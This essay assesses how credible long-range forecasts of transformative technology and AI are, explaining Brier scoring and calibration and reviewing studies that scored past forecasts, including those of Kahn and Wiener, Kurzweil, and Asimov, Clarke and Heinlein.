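# How credible are long-range forecasts that advanced technology will transform civilisation?

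## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

A long-range technology forecast is a claim about what a technology will be able to do, or what it will change, at least ten years ahead. The forecast horizon is the time between making the forecast and the date it concerns. The most ambitious forecasts are about transformative technology, which changes economic and social life about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scientists have made such forecasts about biology for a century and about machine intelligence for at least sixty years. The heads of AI companies now make them too.

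### Haldane, Good and Hassabis

On 4 February 1923 the Cambridge biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper to a discussion society called the Heretics. The printed version, *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (Haldane, 1924), argued that the centre of scientific interest had moved from physics and chemistry to biology, and that the practical uses of biology would unsettle society far more than Darwin's theory had. Haldane put the details into an imaginary undergraduate essay from 150 years later, which dates the first child grown outside the womb to 1951 and describes how the technique spread and affected the family. He called exact prophecy "almost hopeless" and compared himself to a seventeenth-century chemist, who would have made laughable errors about how chemistry would be used but would have been right that it would have practical uses.

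The British statistician Good gave the classic statement of the forecast for machine intelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

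Much of this follows from Good's definition, because a machine that outdoes humans at everything intellectual also outdoes them at designing machines. But an intelligence explosion also requires each gain in ability to more than offset the growing difficulty of the next gain, and the definition does not establish that it would.

The third example is from June 2026, when Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, spoke at Stanford about AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly an AI system able to do nearly all the mental work humans do, though definitions differ. McDowell (2026) reports his view that AGI could have "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution… 10 times faster". In a podcast interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he put a "very good chance" on AGI within five years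 and expected the change to unfold over a decade instead of a century. He also thought several major advances were still missing, including continuous learning and long-term planning. He said the estimate had not changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg expected the work to take twenty years. This implies two forecast horizons, about 2030 for AGI and about 2040 for most of its effects.

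### Four claims in one

Each of these forecasts combines four claims: that the technology is possible, that it will arrive by some date, that it will spread, and that it will then have the stated consequences. The first two claims make up a capability forecast. The third is about diffusion, the spread of a technology from first working example to general use, and the fourth is an impact forecast.

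The four can fail separately. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, in a passage that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The century ended without one, which counts against Good's timing but doesn't settle whether such a machine is possible. Diffusion can fail even when a product exists and is cheap. Haldane thought that acid sodium phosphate, which German miners were taking to work longer, might become as normal a drink as coffee or tea, but it never did.

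Consequences can lag behind capability too, and some AI executives allow for this. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the takeoff had started, but conceded that the world was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives separate estimates for capability and disruption. In a January 2026 essay, he thought that AI more capable than everyone might be only one to two years away, but allowed one to five years for it to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs (Parekh quotes the passage in *AI*). A reader could believe the first estimate and doubt the second. The reverse is less natural but also possible, since AI well short of Amodei's standard might disrupt many jobs.

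Others divide the claim differently. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, splits it into six nested questions, from whether a superintelligent machine is possible at all to how humans would live alongside such machines if no single one came to dominate. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use three: whether human-level AI will come before 2100, whether vastly superhuman AI would follow, and whether the result would be ruinous or hugely beneficial depending on whether it was controlled. They also decline to tell detailed stories about the future, because a story made of many probable steps can be improbable as a whole.

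Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a technology is possible, 80% that it arrives on time if it is possible, 80% that it spreads if it arrives, and 80% that it has the stated consequences if it spreads. The whole claim then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so it is less likely than not even though each step is likely.

This argument is easy to abuse. A critic can split a claim into twenty steps, give each a 90% chance, and multiply them to get 12%, but that figure is too low if success at the early steps makes the later ones nearly certain. The multiplication also covers only one route to the outcome, and a broad claim can come true in many ways. Haldane's seventeenth-century chemist would have lost almost any bet on a specific application but won a bet that applications would come. However, a broad claim gives little guidance to anyone who has to act on it.

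### Where the numbers come from

Forecasters use five main methods. In judgement, one person weighs whatever seems relevant and names an outcome, as Haldane and Hassabis did. A survey gathers many people's judgements and reports the median or average. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series. In 1995, for example, the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly projected that a machine would pass the top human level in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020). A model derives the outcome from assumed relations between quantities, so it can give a date for something that shows no trend of its own. A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail, often to help people prepare for it and without assigning it a probability.

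Forecasts of transformation nearly always go beyond a trend and rely on a model. Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* illustrates the difference with a pot of water that has warmed from 70° to 150° Fahrenheit. There are no bubbles yet, and so no trend in bubbles, but someone who watches the thermometer and knows that water boils at 212° can still predict them. The rising temperature is the trend, and the boiling point is the model. People know the boiling point because they have boiled water before, but nobody has yet seen the corresponding threshold for AI that transforms society.

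### What makes a forecast scorable

Before a forecast can be scored, it needs resolution criteria, the stated conditions under which it will count as true or false. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that a forecast is generally of little value unless its target is well specified and can be evaluated unambiguously. They suggest that past AI forecasts may have done badly partly because most targeted a general notion of machine intelligence, which has no metric, rather than something measurable like a chess rating.

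Haldane predicted in one sentence that in fifty years light would cost about a fiftieth of its price at the time, and that there would be "no more night in our cities". The price forecast can be scored because it has a quantity and a date. A scorer would have to decide whether to count the lamp as well as the power, and how to treat inflation, but could decide both in advance. The end of night has no obvious test, since one judge might accept a well-lit street at two in the morning and another might not.

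Statements by AI leaders have the same problem. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which AI surpasses humans (Fortune, 2026). A month earlier at Stanford, Hassabis had placed the world in its "foothills". The two men run competing laboratories and were looking at much the same technology, but without an agreed test for the singularity, no observation could settle which of them was right. Altman's 2025 essay was easier to test. It said that systems that can "figure out novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. The commentary *Thanks For the Memos* grants that this is bold, subject to the "may" and to what "novel insights" and "tasks in the real world" mean. The "may" is the bigger problem, because a scorer can propose a meaning for "novel insights", but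 the absence of such robots in 2027 would not contradict a statement that they may arrive.

A forecast can define its event precisely and still be hard to score because its date is vague. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks on a task, and able to run as millions of copies at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. A panel could probably agree on whether such a system existed. But he writes that it might be one to two years away and might also be "considerably further out", which covers nearly every outcome. Elsewhere in the essay he is more specific, giving it "a decent chance" of arriving in one to two years and "a very strong chance" of arriving in the next few, but a scorer would still have to guess what percentages he had in mind.

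### Scoring probabilities

Percentages matter because counting hits misses most of the difference between good forecasters and bad ones. Suppose a bold forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance, a cautious one gives each 60%, and six of the events happen. Both thought every event more likely than not, so each scores six hits out of ten.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

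| | Gap squared, six events that happened | Gap squared, four that did not | Average over ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold (90%) | 0.1² = 0.01 each | 0.9² = 0.81 each | (0.06 + 3.24) / 10 = 0.33 |
| Cautious (60%) | 0.4² = 0.16 each | 0.6² = 0.36 each | (0.96 + 1.44) / 10 = 0.24 |

The bold forecaster's confidence improved the score a little on the six successes and worsened it a lot on the four failures. Someone who knew nothing about the events could have beaten the bold forecaster by answering 50% to everything, which would have scored 0.25.

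That 50% rule is an example of a baseline, a simple rival method that a forecaster has to beat to be credited with skill. "No change" is a common baseline, and "the trend continues" is usually harder to beat. Haldane's forecast for the price of light requires a fall of about 7.5% a year for fifty years. If the price had already been falling at that rate, a correct forecast would show only that he could extend an existing trend.

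Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The cautious forecaster was perfectly calibrated, giving 60% to events of which 60% happened. If a forecaster gives the same probability q to every event in a set, and a share f of them happen, the Brier score is f(1 − f) + (q − f)². Here f is 0.6, so the first term is 0.24 for both forecasters. The second term is zero for the cautious forecaster and 0.3², or 0.09, for the bold one, so calibration accounts for the whole difference between their scores. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing the events that will happen from those that will not, as the cautious one was. Someone who had given 90% to the six events that happened and 10% to the other four would have scored 0.01.

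A forecaster can achieve this kind of calibration knowing only the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in comparable past cases. Those cases form the reference class, and people disagree about which ones to include. AGI within five years might be compared with past predictions of human-level machines, which would give a low base rate, or with engineering goals that several rich companies were pursuing at once with measurable progress, which would give a higher one. There is no rule for choosing the class, and a forecaster who has already settled on an answer can usually find a class that supports it.

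A hindcast tests a forecasting method without waiting for the future. The tester gives the method only the data up to some past date and compares its forecast with what followed. For instance, one could cut the chess ratings off at 1985 and see what year the trend line gives for machine supremacy. But the tester already knows how things turned out, which can bias the choice of series even if the method sees no later data. Testers won't test the method on a game in which programs stalled unless they deliberately look for one.

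### Forecasts for 2060

These scoring methods can't yet be applied to a forecast whose date lies decades ahead. Karnofsky gives transformative AI, by which he chiefly means AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A Brier score requires a known outcome, recorded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The 2060 forecast could be scored early if such AI arrives in the 2030s, but a 0 can't be recorded until 2060 is over. Even then the result will reveal almost nothing about the forecaster, because a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Distinguishing between forecasters takes scores from many forecasts, and the first arrival of transformative AI is a single event.

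Karnofsky writes that he has no clearly relevant track record on such questions, and that he cannot look back through a stock of similar forecasts the way election forecasters can check how well polls did in earlier races. He does not think this is a reason to ignore the possibility of transformation or to assume that it is far off. He has a point, because "not this century" is also a forecast for 2100 and is just as impossible to score today. Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 32 experts to say what research on AI forecasting should tackle first. Among the 15 who took part, ways of validating forecasts that have only partly resolved were among the highest priorities.

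All the evidence on whether to believe a forecast for 2060 is indirect. The forecaster's short-range record may be a poor guide to their accuracy over decades, and a hindcast tests a method on a past that its user already knows. Old long-range forecasts whose dates have passed come closest to a direct test because they also looked decades ahead. But other people made them, mostly about other technologies.

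## Large collections of old technology forecasts, scored

Several research teams have scored large collections of long-range forecasts whose dates had passed or nearly passed. The success rates they found for technology forecasts range from 14% to 76%. Much of that difference comes from what each team counted as a success, so the rates mean little without the scoring rules.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

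In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (the expert could not see what the forecasters had been thinking). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% passed.

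The pass rate was about 80% in computers and communication and about half or less in each of the other eight fields, which included health, defence, and biotechnology with agriculture. The four best-rated forecasts included "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The four worst-rated included human hibernation, listed once for hours or days and once for months or years, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

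Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more than 45% of the innovations on their main list to arrive. They wrote that responsible people thought each one very likely before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. They described a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Muehlhauser reasons that they gave everything on the main list a probability above 83%. If they gave each item 90% and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% throughout. Kahn and Wiener denied trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser found hundreds of statements in the book that read most naturally as predictions.

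The pass rate also depends on the grader. Albright's eight judges differed greatly over how many of the forecasts had come true, and as a panel they passed 45%. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the same hundred forecasts alone and judged that 49% had clearly happened by the turn of the century and another 25% had come close. He did not count the near misses, but including them would have raised his pass rate to 74%.

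### Scoring the date as well as the event

Albright's judges could count a forecast as correct whether the innovation arrived in 1970 or 1999. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also took account of timing. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a ten-year horizon, so it succeeds if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

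Fye and colleagues scored about 300 technology forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which reviews earlier scoring studies, gives the forecasts' success rates as 38 to 39% for horizons up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. The margin of error allowed on the date grew with the horizon, from a year and a half either side for a five-year forecast to six years either side for a twenty-year one, so the long-range forecasts did worse even with a wider margin. Fye and colleagues also found that expert judgement produced the most forecasts whose events eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting dates.

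Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, then repeated the exercise for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) covers forecasts made at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from space technology to population. The team registered its plan publicly in advance, though it later changed part of its list of documents. It found 761 forecasts specific enough to assess and established what had happened for 435 of them.

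Under the same 30% rule, accuracy did not fall with longer horizons beyond ten years: 34% of ten-year forecasts succeeded, compared with 33% of those for 11 to 20 years and 36% of those for more than 20. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, more than double the 14% that Fye's team had found. The choice of documents probably explains some of this difference, because success varied a lot between them. NASA's forecasters got 19 of 28 right in *Outlook for Space*, while Gordon and Helmer of the RAND Corporation got 11 of 61 right in their 1964 report.

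Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every forecasting method did better than guessing. The figures do not support this for expert judgement, which succeeded in 10 of 58 cases, or 17%. The statistical test assumed that a method was at least as good as guessing and rejected that assumption only if the results were much worse. Expert judgement passed, but this does not show whether it is better or worse than guessing. Mullins also dropped 12 outlying forecasts, all of them failures, before running the test.

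In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, which he commissioned. In a note to the essay on Open Philanthropy's website, he explains that Mullins scored every forecast as if it gave the date of a first occurrence. One forecast from 1975 described the deep-space antennas that would be in place in 1985. The antennas were already in place in 1972, so Mullins marked the forecast as wrong by 13 years, even though it may have described 1985 correctly. Another forecast was that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, so it had no first occurrence to put a date on.

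### Scoring only whether the technology exists

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, examined forecasts of ground-warfare technology for 2020. They drew 81 statements from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, including a news magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements within their expertise. A technology counted as available if anyone in a developed country had demonstrated a complete system that passed its tests, put it on sale, or used it, even experimentally. The scorers did not consider how widely armies had adopted it, since adoption depends on wars and politics as well as engineering. With partial credit for partly correct statements, the average score was 0.76.

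Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the statements pointed to a line of research that was still active and promising. This is a weak test, because a forecast can pass it even if the weapon has not been built.

Even the 0.76 is hard to interpret. Many of the original forecasts were conditional, for example that a technology might become available if research made enough progress. Kott and Perconti rewrote these as plain statements that the technology would be available by 2020. A forecaster who gave a technology a one-in-three chance therefore gets full credit if it became available and none if it did not, so the score cannot show whether one in three was a good estimate. Michael O'Hanlon, whose book supplied more of the statements than any other source, had discussed his uncertainties at length.

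The scoring also took place before 2020, although some of the forecasts were for 2025. This probably lowered the average a little, since technologies marked as missing could still have arrived in time. Early scoring would have helped the few forecasts that something would not exist, because there was less time for them to be proved wrong.

Some of the 81 statements contradict each other. Two of the sources expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no laser weapons on any ground or air platform. Two statements about electromagnetic guns conflict in a similar way. At most one statement in each pair can be entirely right, so the 0.76 is a combined score for forecasters who disagreed, rather than any individual's score.

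Kott and Perconti consider it a far more profound limitation that they scored only the technologies forecasters had mentioned and did not count those they had missed. Suppose that 60 of the technologies on the list arrived, along with another 60 important ones that no forecaster had mentioned. The forecasters would have anticipated half of what was coming, but their score would be the same as if they had anticipated all of it. Albright, Fye and Mullins also began with lists of forecasts, so their success rates also leave out technologies that no forecaster mentioned.

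Kott and Perconti describe their result as broadly consistent with that of Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011), who checked forecasts about mental health care made in 1981. The forecasters had predicted that nine developments would happen and nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right. Coin tosses would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but the sample is tiny. Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, checked 31 scenarios from 1987, which brings this line of work to only 49 scenarios in two neighbouring fields.

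Both sets of forecasts came from the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Kreling reports in *Should we trust the oracle?* that the forecasts in another Delphi study, from 1969, turned out to be over-optimistic. When researchers returned to the contributors, Kreling adds, many had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

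### Why 14% and 76% do not contradict each other

Suppose someone forecast in 1995 that a technology would exist in 2020. 30% of the 25-year horizon is seven and a half years, so under Fye's rule the technology has to arrive between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Under Kott and Perconti's rule it only has to exist by 2020.

| Year the technology arrives | Fye and colleagues | Kott and Perconti |
|---|---|---|
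| 2008 | Fails, too early | Passes |
| 2016 | Passes | Passes |
| 2024 | Passes | Fails, too late |
| Never | Fails | Fails |

If five of ten such technologies arrived before mid-2012, two between then and 2020, one in 2024 and two never, Fye's team would report a 30% success rate and Kott and Perconti 70%. Kott and Perconti's rule also sets no earliest date, so a technology that already existed when the forecaster wrote would pass. Forecasters do predict things that already exist. Gordon and Helmer expected soldiers to have a lightweight personal rocket weapon by 1984, but Mullins points out that the bazooka dates from 1942.

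Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins that remained after outliers were removed, 152 (36%) met the 30% rule, but 236 (56%) concerned an event that happened at some point. Ignoring the date therefore raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. Kott and Perconti's 76% is another 20 points higher, presumably because their forecasts were easier, their scoring was more lenient, or both.

Scores also depend on what counts as a technology having arrived. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reports that only four of the 40 breakthrough technologies named by MIT's magazine *Technology Review* went on to exceed $10 billion in sales. The paper compares this 10% with the 40% or more that Kahn and Wiener got right, which is unfair to the magazine, because Albright's judges did not require any particular level of sales. Kott and Perconti's scorers would have accepted a tested prototype,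 whereas $10 billion in sales requires widespread use. Forecasts of transformation are claims about widespread use and impact, so a high score for predicting that technologies will exist gives them only limited support.

### Muehlhauser's seven reasons for caution

Muehlhauser wanted to know how much to rely on forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He concluded, for seven reasons, that past forecasting exercises provide little evidence about this.

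Many old forecasts are too imprecise to judge. A forecast from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is precise enough to judge. Albright's judges disagreed most over ambiguous items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. Kott and Perconti left out the vaguest statements, but their scorers still had to guess what many of the others meant. Fye's team found that government documents needed more interpretation than other sources, and Mullins's team needed at least moderate interpretation for 41% of the forecasts it scored.

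Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. In 1980 forecasters expected 400 cities to have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but Mullins's team could not find figures for that year and had to estimate. The team reached no verdict on 43% of the assessable forecasts, for lack of time or evidence, and those forecasts might have scored better or worse than the rest. Kott and Perconti had to exclude technologies that were too sensitive to assess using public information.

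Muehlhauser's third reason is that forecasters seldom stated their confidence in numbers. The success rates in all five studies are shares of hits or averages of partial hits, so they can't be used to assess calibration unless someone reconstructs the missing probabilities, as he did for Kahn and Wiener.

These studies also usually lack a good baseline, and without one, forecasters who made easy predictions look skilled. Neither Albright nor Kott and Perconti provide one. Fye and Mullins both compare their results with random guessing, but Muehlhauser finds neither comparison convincing. Mullins's random guesses are spread evenly over a 36-year range, which no sensible forecaster would do. A better baseline would have extended existing trends or used what educated people at the time expected. The 1981 mental health forecasts have a natural baseline of 50%, because each was a choice between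 two answers, but someone who predicted no change every time might have beaten that.

Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much incentive to be accurate. As far as he can tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range exercises ever went back to score them. One of Kott and Perconti's sources is a novel, which was written to entertain readers. Parente did return to his 1987 survey, but forecasters have little incentive to be accurate when the check is thirty years away.

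Sixth, these studies can rarely show why some forecasts were better than others, because nobody assigned the methods at random. In Mullins, quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time and expert judgement 16%. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's report, so we cannot tell whether the method was weak, the report was weak, or the questions were unusually hard. This uncertainty matters in medicine, because Doos, Packer and colleagues (2016), in *Past speculations of the future*, found that forecasters of health technology mainly consult experts and often use no other method. The researchers had not yet examined how accurate those forecasts were.

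Finally, past forecasts may differ too much from the ones that matter now. Muehlhauser was thinking of forecasts by a grantmaker's staff, which are written quickly and often concern events without clear precedents. Forecasts that machine intelligence or biotechnology will transform society resemble population projections and laser-guided tank rounds even less. Kahn and Wiener's list is closer in ambition, but Albright's study of it has most of the other problems. Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting experiments largely avoid these problems, though the results available to him in 2019 were mostly for horizons of five years or less.

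### Why information technology was easier to forecast

Two of the other studies also found that forecasts did better in computing and related fields, where Albright's figure was 80%. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for 38 statements about information technology (sensing, command and control, and cyber and electronic warfare), and 0.65 for 43 statements about physical technology (weapons, protection and vehicles). Fye's team found forecasts about computers and robotics more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

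The gap in Kott and Perconti is unlikely to be due to chance. They calculate that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if half-right statements count as hits, and less than 4% if they do not. These percentages are somewhat too low, because the calculation treats the statements as independent when many of them share an author. The physical group also includes the contradictory statements about lasers and electromagnetic guns, which guarantee about two misses. Leaving those out would raise the physical average only to about 0.68.

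Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to trends already apparent in 1967. Components were becoming more capable and cheaper. Greater capability made more complex applications possible, while lower costs allowed more people to experiment and contribute, which helped sustain the trend. Someone who expected this to continue could foresee computers throughout business without knowing which machines or companies would succeed, whereas no similar trend supported the forecast of human hibernation.

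This is plausible, but none of the scoring studies tests it. A fair test would need to select trends using only what people knew in 1967, and to include trends that later stopped. Wording may also have helped, since "pervasive business use of computers" doesn't specify what the computers would do, whereas hibernation for months is a single difficult feat. Kott and Perconti say the reasons for the gap are far from obvious, but suggest that the nature and maturity of the technologies play a part.

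Their more detailed results fit Albright's explanation fairly well. Among the physical categories, weapons that strike targets out of sight did best, averaging 0.75, compared with 0.50 for weapons that fire at visible targets. The out-of-sight category includes many drones and guided munitions, which depend heavily on sensors and computing, so the true advantage of information technology may be larger than the gap between 0.87 and 0.65.

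If Albright is right, a forecast about AI does not become more credible just because AI runs on computers. Cheaper and faster computers led fairly directly to wider business use, but a forecast of AGI also needs a model of what AGI would require.

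## The records of individual futurists and AI pioneers

Success rates for large collections of forecasts average over forecasters of very different ability. Many futurists claim to do far better than average and cite their own records as evidence, so those records need checking. The record of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, has attracted the most attention. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse like a human, by 2029. Estimates of his predictions' accuracy range from 7% to 86%.

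### Kurzweil's scores

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, helped spread the 86% figure. He wrote that of 147 predictions by Kurzweil, 115 had proved correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) gives the same total, 127 of 147, for Kurzweil's assessment of himself. The software engineer Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, using the version online when Diamandis's article appeared. He found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could grade were correct, or 7%.

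Armstrong asked volunteers to grade 172 predictions for 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, on a five-point scale from true to false. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019. The grades for the 2019 predictions were 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

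| Who graded | Predictions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia | The same book's predictions for 2009 | 30% true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's volunteers in 2020 | 105, for 2019 | 24% true or weakly true |
| Luu | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% |

Some of the spread comes from differences between the sets of predictions. The graders also followed different rules, and three predictions show how much that mattered.

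Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 cables would be disappearing and computer components would communicate wirelessly. Armstrong, who graded ten predictions himself before calling for volunteers, rated this one weakly true because wireless components had spread, although his own office was full of cables. Luu marked it wrong because cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022.

Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use in 2019. Genetic algorithms are programs that evolve solutions by imitating natural selection. Luu marked the prediction wrong because the "and" required both technologies to be in wide use. One commenter on Armstrong's post found it impressive despite the failure of the part about genetic algorithms, because people in 1999 would have dismissed the idea. Neural networks turned out to be the technology behind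 modern AI, so under a strict reading Kurzweil gets no credit for what was probably the most important forecast on the list.

The third prediction was that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list split this into two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. This gave Kurzweil one success out of two, even though the forecast's only bold claim had failed. The list Luu used includes only the intelligent roads.

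Luu thinks 24% is far too generous for the 2019 predictions. He counts only "true" ratings as successes, and he objects to pooling all the ratings because volunteers could skip predictions. When he averages the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 round to "true". But averaging pulls any prediction that divided the volunteers towards the middle of the scale, so it also lowers the share rated "false", from 52% of the pooled ratings to 30% of the predictions (32 of 105). Skipping can't have mattered much, because 24 of the 34 volunteers rated every prediction. The pooled figures are the better summary, and they still show a poor record, with "false" and "weakly false" ratings outnumbering favourable ones by almost three to one.

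None of these scores accounts for how difficult the predictions were. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* instructed its volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, and gave "people will breathe oxygen" as an example of a true one. The volunteers' top-rated prediction was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Luu found that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be the dull ones. One was that there would be no global economic collapse. Another was that cochlear implants would be widely used, which required only that a slow existing trend continue. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by Kurzweil's admirers, that a low score is respectable for someone who makes such bold claims.

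Armstrong considered even a 30% success rate much better than chance. When readers asked what the chance rate was, nobody could say, because there is no obvious way to generate random predictions about the future of technology. As a workable baseline, one reader proposed asking ordinary people in advance which of Kurzweil's predictions they agreed with and then comparing the scores, but this would have had to start in 1999.

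### Exponential growth in everything

Kurzweil derives his forecasts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Technology helps people develop better technology, so he expects progress to be exponential and the growth rate itself to rise. He accepts that any single technology eventually levels off, but expects a new one to take over each time. He has written that one can chart the trend with "remarkable precision" in computing, where there are measures such as calculations per second per dollar.

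In a 2001 essay he applied the law to human lifespans. He wrote that they had grown by a few days a year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth, and were now growing by "almost a half a year every year". He predicted that within ten years the gain would exceed a year every year, so people's remaining life expectancy would increase as they aged.

Luu checked Kurzweil's starting figure and found that life expectancy was rising each year by about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with most of the worldwide gain coming from fewer unusually early deaths. Among longer-lived groups, which are a better guide to how far lifespans can stretch, the gain was about 0.1. Kurzweil's figure required the annual gain to double within ten years, whereas the American figure required a fivefold increase and the figure for longer-lived groups a tenfold one. A graph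 of life expectancy since 1950 would have shown a roughly straight line beginning to flatten. By 2016, 15 years after making the forecast, Kurzweil had moved its date from 2011 to 2029.

Kurzweil picked a favourable number, rounded it upwards, and did not plot the series that would have contradicted him. Luu calls this "rounding up", and also faults him for reading the shape of a curve without asking what produces it. Around 2000 Kurzweil expected growth in computer performance to accelerate, although Luu recalls that undergraduate courses were already teaching that it would soon run into physical limits.

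This explains the failures in medicine and hardware well, but Kurzweil did better on software. The commenter who defended the neural-net forecast pointed out that speech recognition, live captioning and translation had become good enough only in the few years before 2020, and that nobody extending the methods of 1999 would have expected them. Some other forecasts came true late. Luu rejected the forecast that computers would be making their own art and music in every field by 2019, but programs that do so were in common use within a few years of that date. A scorer who checked the list today would give Kurzweil more than 7%, although his forecasts about lifespans would still fail.

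### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky, whose forecast for 2060 appeared earlier, wanted to know whether thoughtful people who are not specialist forecasters can say anything useful about the distant future. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* explains that he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. They were famous for their stories, so choosing them did not favour people known for predicting well.

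In about eight weeks, Arb collected roughly a third of that nonfiction, extracted the predictions and marked each as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky counted the predictions made at least thirty years ahead. He left the "ambiguous or near miss" predictions out of his percentages, but the last column below counts them as wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right (Karnofsky) | Share right (strict) |
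|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in the works. He also expected people to use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. In 1949, Clarke predicted robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Heinlein wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered the cold.

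Karnofsky found Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad, and judged the overall record "fine". Arb itself concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

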